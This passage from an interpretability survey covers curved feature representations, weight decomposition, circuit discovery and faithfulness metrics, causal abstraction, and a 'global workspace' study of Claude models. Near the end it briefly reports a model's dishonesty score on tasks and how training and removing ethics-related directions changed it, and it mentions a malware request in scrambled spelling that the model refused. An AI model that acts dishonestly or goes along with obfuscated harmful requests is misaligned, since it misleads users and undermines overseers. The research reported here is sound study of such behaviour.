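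Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, which is evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary will cut a curve into ever finer pieces, though some latents did split by line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models have latents with similar hill-shaped responses, and that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

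### Refutation or extension?

The linear representation hypothesis makes two separate claims, as Engels and colleagues point out. One is that each feature lies along a line, and the other is that an activation is a sum of a few features. Circles and curves challenge only the first. Bhalla and colleagues write the extended version as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where each mᵢ is a position on some shape, each fᵢ places that shape in activation space, and only a few terms are present at once. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this is the original hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a model to study and do not claim that networks obey it.

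Some researchers count the extension as part of the hypothesis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses "weak linear representation hypothesis" for the claim that representations are sums of nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are rays. This differs from the weak form described earlier, in which some features are directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "linear representation hypothesis" refers to a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

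The name matters less than what each version rules out. The character count is a good counterexample to the strong form, because the attention heads' operation makes sense for the curve as a whole, and no single direction could support it. A defender can correctly reply that ten directions describe the same activations almost as well, but this reply gives up the idea that each direction can be understood in isolation. The defender's case is better for weekdays, because a dictionary yields something close to seven separate states.

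The extended hypothesis needs limits, because if a feature could have any shape in any number of dimensions, the whole activation space would count as one feature and no result could refute the hypothesis. To be testable, it must specify how many dimensions the shape occupies, what the positions between known examples mean, and which later components use them.

### Splitting up the weights

Even a correct curve describes only what a layer contains at one moment, so Gurnee and colleagues had to examine the heads' weights to find out what happened to the curve. Researchers who work on parameter decomposition start with the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, a 2025 paper, argues that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. Transcoders replace an MLP with a different kind of function, which makes it hard to say which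 weights to edit.

The method splits all the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any input. In papers on the subject, "faithfulness" means only that the components add up to the original weights. This is narrower than the usual sense, because components can add up correctly and still divide the computation in the wrong places.

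Suppose a weight matrix turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), and every input lies along (1, 1) or (1, −1). One could split the matrix by rows, with one component computing 2a + b and the other a + 2b, but every input would then require both. Alternatively, one component could output 1.5(a + b) times (1, 1), and the other 0.5(a − b) times (1, −1). These also add up to the original matrix, but each input requires only one of them, so this split scores better under the method.

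The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. It estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of components per input. Apollo Research reports that it largely recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including the toy model of superposition. The method needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for bigger models.

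Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with small pieces of one matrix at a time:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Much like a neuron, each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A second network predicts each piece's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then scales every piece by a random amount between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with importance 0 must therefore be removable in whole or in part, alongside any combination of other unimportant pieces. The method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

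*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The paper added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to scale the unimportant pieces. It divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with an average of 205 on each token.

| Pieces of the weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
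|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All learned pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. The full set of pieces contains almost all of the model, but much is lost when only the important ones are kept. OpenAI's dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 recovered about 10%. The 8% to 27% here is for a whole model, so it compares well, but the models are too different for a firm conclusion.

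The adversarial test went less well. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. Removing some combinations of the pieces marked unimportant therefore changes the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but this doesn't settle how much robustness is enough.

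One of the more useful results is that pieces of the attention layers spread over several heads, whereas the usual unit of analysis is a single head. One pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

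### Is this the dictionary approach again?

Like sparse autoencoders, this method learns a long list of simple parts, rewards explanations that use few of them, and relies on people or other models to label the results. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a podcast interview with Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced the work as inspired by sparse autoencoders, and if so, it may have the same faults.

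Sharkey calls the first method a sort of "model unmerging", as though the network had begun as a huge collection of specialists that must be separated again. The 2026 paper, of which Sharkey is a core author, replies more specifically that a dictionary only has to rebuild activations, which leaves room for feature splitting, while pieces of the weights must add up to a fixed total and must not disrupt the output if they are switched on when not needed. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies, random scaling would often switch on several copies together, and the output would be too large.

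The researchers tested this by varying the number of available pieces eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in small models.

The reply is weaker on other points. The learned pieces do not add up exactly to the original weights, so the method puts the difference in an extra component that it treats as unimportant. Dropping that component accounts for the fall from 100% to 82% in the table. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation along v was positive or negative, like the two poles of a gated neuron. Under the usual training objectives, the pieces caused less loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this general advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues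 matched the objectives.

The other open question is whether the approach works on larger models. When announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called it "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Llama-3.1-8B, the subject of much of the work on curves, is about 120 times as large as the model they decomposed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that needs less compute and looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. This could suit an auditor investigating one behaviour, but it would not give a complete inventory of the model's mechanisms.

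## Circuits and algorithms, and how to test them by intervention

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need more than a list of units, whether those are neurons, latents, curves or pieces of the weights. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. In a transformer, the shared residual stream gives nearly every node an edge to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output through a few of these nodes and edges.

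### Finding a circuit

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, and pair each prompt with an altered one that lacks the information the behaviour depends on.
2. Choose the kind of node, such as heads, neurons or latents.
3. Score each node or edge by patching in its activation from the altered prompt and measuring the change in output.
4. Keep the parts with large effects and prune the rest.
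5. Work out what each remaining part does, and test that separately.

The best-known result is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. The logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The altered prompts had the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so no repeated name indicated the answer.

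Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched only chosen paths out of a head to separate its direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. Three heads directly raised the logit difference. They attended mainly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers fed these heads other names. The name they were given was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that direct this attention and the heads those depend on, and ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

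| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals a repetition |
| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | Brings the signal to the last word and steers the name movers away from "John" |
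| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if an ablation disables the name movers |

The repetition signal mostly encodes where the repeated name first appeared, much like a pointer in a computer program. When the researchers patched in the signal from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

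If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the story made GPT-2 prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

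### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when a researcher ablates everything outside circuit C, and let M be the whole model. C∖K means C without the nodes in K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of nodes in C.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is a set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

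The last two criteria allow for redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, each able to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but not complete, because removing that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still answers correctly. If the circuit includes both, removing a node from one changes nothing until the other is gone, so minimality allows the researcher to remove K, here the other sub-circuit, first.

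The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Every node changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some K. The circuit did worse on completeness. Random choices of K gave small gaps, but a search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have seemed better if judged by faithfulness alone, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

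The 87% also depends on parts of the model that the circuit does not explain. The researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

### Why one circuit can have several scores

Suppose a circuit consists of one head, which favours "Mary" with strength a = 3. A component outside the circuit outputs b, which represents how strongly the sentence suggests that a name comes next. A later layer, which stays in place, computes the logit difference as a × min(b, 2), so raising b above 2 has no effect. On the original prompt, b is 2 and the logit difference is 6. b is 0 on one reference prompt and 4 on another.

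| Replacement for b | Logit difference | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0% |
| Mean of the reference prompts, 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 100% |
| Resampled from each reference prompt, then averaged | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | 50% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation tests whether the head can do the whole task, including recognising that a name should come next. Mean ablation tests whether the head picks the right name given a typical signal. Resampling tests whether it still picks the right name when the signal varies as it would between real prompts.

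*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. When the IOI circuit was rescored, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. A score above 100% is also a mismatch between the circuit and the model, although it looks like success.

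The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 8 and 1, and the circuit's are 6 and 3, both pairs average 4.5 and the score is 100%. But the prompts score 75% and 300% separately, which average 187.5%. On the IOI circuit, averaging the separate percentages also gave a much higher result, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well.

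A circuit is defined only relative to a set of prompts, a metric and an ablation. Miller and colleagues showed how the ablation matters using transformers compiled from short programs, where the algorithm is known exactly. In one of them, a certain edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Three automatic discovery methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly when the correct circuits were defined using the same ablation as the methods.

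### Formal tests of published circuits

Researchers also need to know how large a score must be to be meaningful. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remainder is still related to that of the full model. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures how much one of the path's edges matters, as a baseline for an irrelevant edge. Any circuit edge that matters no more than this baseline counts as unnecessary.

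| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (giving a war an end year after its start year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues found that removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or half of those from the greater-than circuit, barely changed the circuit's faithfulness. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because the edges were removed from an otherwise complete circuit. A backup head's connections may look useless there because the regular heads are still working.

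Failures are more informative than passes, because a circuit can pass the equivalence and independence tests when there are too few data to detect a difference or a dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault. The failed circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the model.

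### Automatic discovery since 2025

Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output measure m:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ is the activation on the altered one. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between them, so a popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several steps.

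Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they compute faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Here f is the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, with 1 for a circuit that matches the model and 0 for a fully ablated one. They then compute two areas, where k is the share of edges kept:

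CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Leaving out the negative name movers improves a circuit's CPR, which measures how well the circuit does the task, but worsens its CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. Someone who wants to explain the model, including its mistakes, therefore needs CMD.

EAP-IG did best overall. On IOI in GPT-2 it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B the best methods reached 0.01 on IOI but only 0.18 on hard science questions, so results on IOI, the field's favourite task, overstate how well the methods work elsewhere. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants to a competition on the benchmark improved the results by combining methods and by dropping components with unstable contributions.

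A low CMD does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Exact edge patching had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2, yet it did worse than chance at identifying the true edges in a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. It also scores each edge separately, and removing many edges together can have quite a different effect from removing them one at a time.

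*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes meant rejecting a better one that the method had already found. Changing the ablation changed how often this happened and how much was lost.

The choice of prompts also affects how well a circuit scores. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a small circuit found on ordinary two-person IOI sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, which is a sensible minimum test but an easy one to pass. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

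Researchers have only partly adjusted their methods. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness, averages the scores of separate prompt pairs, and patches the circuit's activations from the original prompt into the altered run. Miller and colleagues had warned that patching in this direction lets the restored signal pass through edges outside the circuit. The animacy paper's 85% threshold therefore means something different from the IOI circuit's 87%.

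The IOI circuit is also now too well known to be a fair test of automated researchers, because an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, describes its main classes of attention head, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Attribution graphs and the substitute model

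A head or an MLP can do many unrelated jobs, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses learned latents as nodes. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then replace the MLP outputs with these predictions to get a substitute model. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts that were very easy for the original or that it got wrong.

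That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a more exact substitute for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, and it includes error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict. With these fixed, the influence of one latent on another is linear, and the edge from latent s to latent t has the value

A = a_s × w

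where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting them. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its total input.

The result is an attribution graph. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for outputting each initial in the right position. Full graphs are too large to read, but pruning can typically remove 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. A companion paper applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

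The error nodes make the substitute match the network exactly on the prompt it was built for, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike. Suppose an MLP squares its input x, but the transcoder has learned to output 2x. When x is 3, the MLP outputs 9, the transcoder predicts 6, and the error node adds 3. If a researcher then changes x to 4, the network outputs 16, but the substitute outputs 8 + 3 = 11, because the error node keeps its old value.

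Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap by making the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were still useful for understanding the network, since the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each important edge needs to be tested by its own intervention on the original network.

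The graph leaves out some mechanisms because the method takes attention patterns as given. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the word came from the earlier "Sally", but not why a head attended there, which is the interesting part. It would also miss most of the IOI mechanism, in which the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

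Error nodes make circuits harder to trace on unusual inputs. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find where the refusal began. Using neurons as nodes, as in the subject-verb circuits described earlier, avoids the substitute MLPs but produces larger graphs.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

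Identifying a circuit correctly does not establish which algorithm it implements. Causal abstraction defines this precisely: an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory. It requires an alignment, which assigns each variable a location in the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable.

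The standard test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base input but sets one variable to the value it takes on a source input, then does the same with the matching activations in the network. This is activation patching, with the algorithm's output used to predict the network's output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b, stores S at location L, and then computes S + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. The researcher copies the activations at L from the source run into the base run and reads the network's answer. If the proposal is right, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

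| What L contributes to the answer | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 14 |
| Only a | 9 | 9 |
| Only b | 9 | 11 |
| Only c | 9 | 13 |
| The final sum | 15 | 21 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. An answer of 9 counts against it but does not show which number L holds, because each number in this source is three larger than its counterpart in the base. With (4, 7, 10) as the source, each of the six cases gives a different answer.

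Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer equals the algorithm's. The score depends on which pairs of base and source inputs the researcher chooses. With the source (2, 1, 8), S is again 3, so the predicted answer stays at 6 and a location that contributes nothing would pass. If every source is identical to its base, the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output without any intervention. A high score on well-chosen pairs is good evidence for the algorithm, although other algorithms may score equally well.

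Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a model uses this algorithm, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change its answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, the best method produced the predicted answer on only 65% of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. On easy science questions, researchers could swap the chosen answer with up to 100% accuracy. Low scores can mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that the search missed the right location. Feucht and colleagues found that the same Llama model uses circles to add, which suggests that the carry algorithm is at least incomplete.

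In real networks, a variable rarely has its own set of coordinates, so researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activations so that swaps along some of the new axes match the algorithm as often as possible. DAS performed best overall on the benchmark, while SAE latents did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector. But DAS optimizes the same measure that researchers then report, so they need to test its results on new pairs and control for patching illusions, in which a swap works through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

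### Checking every step

Interchange accuracy compares only final outputs. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation should also get the intermediate steps right. They split the network and the algorithm into the same number of stages, and require a function α that turns activations into the algorithm's values and a function γ that turns those values back into activations. Four conditions, which they call axioms, must then hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

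| Axiom | What must hold at every stage |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm, run from the start, gives the value that α reads from the network |
| Component equivalence | One stage of the algorithm, given the value α read before it, gives the value α reads after it |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all the network's stages so far with the algorithm's leaves the final output the same |
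| Component replaceability | Replacing only that stage leaves the final output the same |

Write tᵢ for the network's stages, hᵢ for the algorithm's, and z for the network's state just before stage i on input x. The two equivalence axioms are then

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(z)) = hᵢ(…h₁(α₀(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(z)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(z))] ≥ 1 − ε

The left-hand sides of the equalities are the same, but on the right the algorithm either runs on its own throughout or takes its input from the network at each stage. The difference matters because errors compound. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Testing one stage at a time would not reveal this. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known explanation of a network for modular addition came with evidence similar to what the component axioms require,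 but none for the prefix axioms.

In the addition example, α must read 3 from L on the input (1, 2, 3), and γ must turn the number 3 into activations from which the network still answers 6. This test is stricter than a swap because activations copied from the source (4, 5, 6) include everything stored at L, perhaps including a and b separately, while γ constructs activations from the number alone. If the copied activations work and the constructed ones fail, the network may be using information that the algorithm omits.

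The translations can make a bad explanation look correct. If α is powerful enough, it could extract a and b from L and compute their sum, even though the network never adds them there. Probes have long had the same problem. The replaceability axioms are a partial safeguard because they test what the network does with the values.

Checking the axioms is easy once the explanation exists, since a researcher only has to count violations on test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the modular addition network and for a two-layer transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. They concluded that the transformer first parses the clauses of the formula and then evaluates possible assignments of true and false. Both networks are small, and each was trained on a single task. Applying the axioms to the IOI circuit would require a translation for every stage, including the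 MLPs and the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, which Wang and colleagues say they do not understand.

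## Psychological and plain-language descriptions

Checking an algorithm stage by stage has so far been practical only for small networks. For large models, some researchers borrow terms from psychology, such as "workspace", "belief" and "deception", or have another language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

Psychological and plain-language descriptions are easy to read, but readers can infer too much from them because a psychological word implies several things at once. Saying that a network has a working memory implies that it holds information briefly, that its capacity is limited, and that other processes use what it holds. If researchers have shown only one of these, the word is just a label for that finding. It starts to explain something when the other implications, which could have been false, turn out to be true.

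### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The most thorough attempt to meet this standard is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues (2026). In global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, many specialised brain processes run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays this role in Anthropic's Claude models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

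They began with directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word. A tiny change to the stream at layer ℓ and token t alters the final layer at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes how. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

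To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, in which the matrix W_U turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The output is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the final layer's coordinates. On a single prompt, the "spider" direction might mainly make the model output "8". Averaging over many prompts tends to remove such prompt-specific effects, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model output "spider".

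The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole stream, in which case their span would exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the points one can reach by adding positive amounts of at most k J-lens vectors, with k usually no more than 25. For example, if k is 1 and the J-lens vectors are three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the J-space is three rays. Adding a step of length 1 along one ray to a step of length 1 along another gives a point directly opposite the third ray, outside the J-space. A vector subspace has to contain all sums of its points, so the J-space isn't a vector subspace.

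It is also a small part of what the model represents. In the layers that behave like a workspace, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. They never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

### Five properties, one of them built in

Gurnee and colleagues list five properties of consciously accessible information and test for each, mostly by swapping the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation.

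| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | It names rugby instead of soccer |
| Control by instruction | Have the model copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2 | "nine" and later "seven" appear in the lens |
| Internal reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; such swaps worked on 70% of two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
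| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match; over 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" in tasks about a Spanish passage | The model says the passage is in French, but still continues it in Spanish |

The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. This made the first result, but not the other four, close to guaranteed, so the other four are better evidence.

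A further control tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The researchers built vectors for unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, that figure fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

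The most distinctive result is that J-lens directions affect some tasks much more than others. The earlier study of line breaking showed that Claude models track line length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a wrapped passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests.

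Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, and suggest that one could define "automatic" as not needing the J-space. That definition would make the selectivity claim true whatever the experiments found. They also have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. A better test would be to classify tasks as flexible or automatic by some other criterion before intervening on the J-space.

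Outside attempts to reproduce the work have had mixed results. Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports tests on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual results replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, which was the evidence that the "France" vector does not work merely by containing some "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of that much smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a workspace, so this result limits the claim but does not refute it.

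### Is it a workspace or a shared store?

The review finds the evidence for a "cognitive space" compelling but takes no strong view on the comparison with a global workspace. Its plainer explanation is that a model that reasons in several steps must store its intermediate results somewhere, and that it is efficient to store them in a form many circuits can read. Most of the experiments in the table fit this explanation as well as they fit the global workspace theory of consciousness. The term "workspace" is therefore justified only if it leads to predictions that don't follow from a shared store alone.

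Gurnee and colleagues make one such prediction. If a model reasons silently with things it could say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when uninterrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles when someone paused a task and asked it to reflect. On uninterrupted tasks, its average dishonesty score in one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the ethics-related J-lens vectors raised it to 0.22. The review objects that several theories could have suggested the same training.

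Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory, looked for closer parallels in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They accept that the J-space makes information globally available, which is one of their two criteria for machine consciousness, and they see early signs of the other, self-monitoring. Their doubts about the J-space's capacity and whether information enters it suddenly led to further experiments at Anthropic.

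In the brain, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either sets off widespread activity, known in workspace theory as ignition, or fades. Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown this in the J-space. Anthropic then gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled near one country or the other. The switch occurred in the whole activation, though somewhat faster in the J-space. Gupta and colleagues found similar jumps between weekdays in Llama, so sudden switching may be common in neural networks and is weak evidence for a workspace.

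Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts at once was too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including animals it had not yet read. Many of the 25 vectors are therefore probably parts of one idea. Dehaene and Naccache accept that there is a limit but say it is unclear whether it resembles the human one.

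A test they inspired comes closer to testing a distinctive prediction. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps hold back a habitual response.

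The model also has no dedicated workspace neurons and no feedback loops within a single pass. It lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, so they doubt that it has a continuous sense of self. They hold that being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. A reader who rejects that premise can accept every experimental result and still deny that Claude is conscious.

### Errors in the first lens

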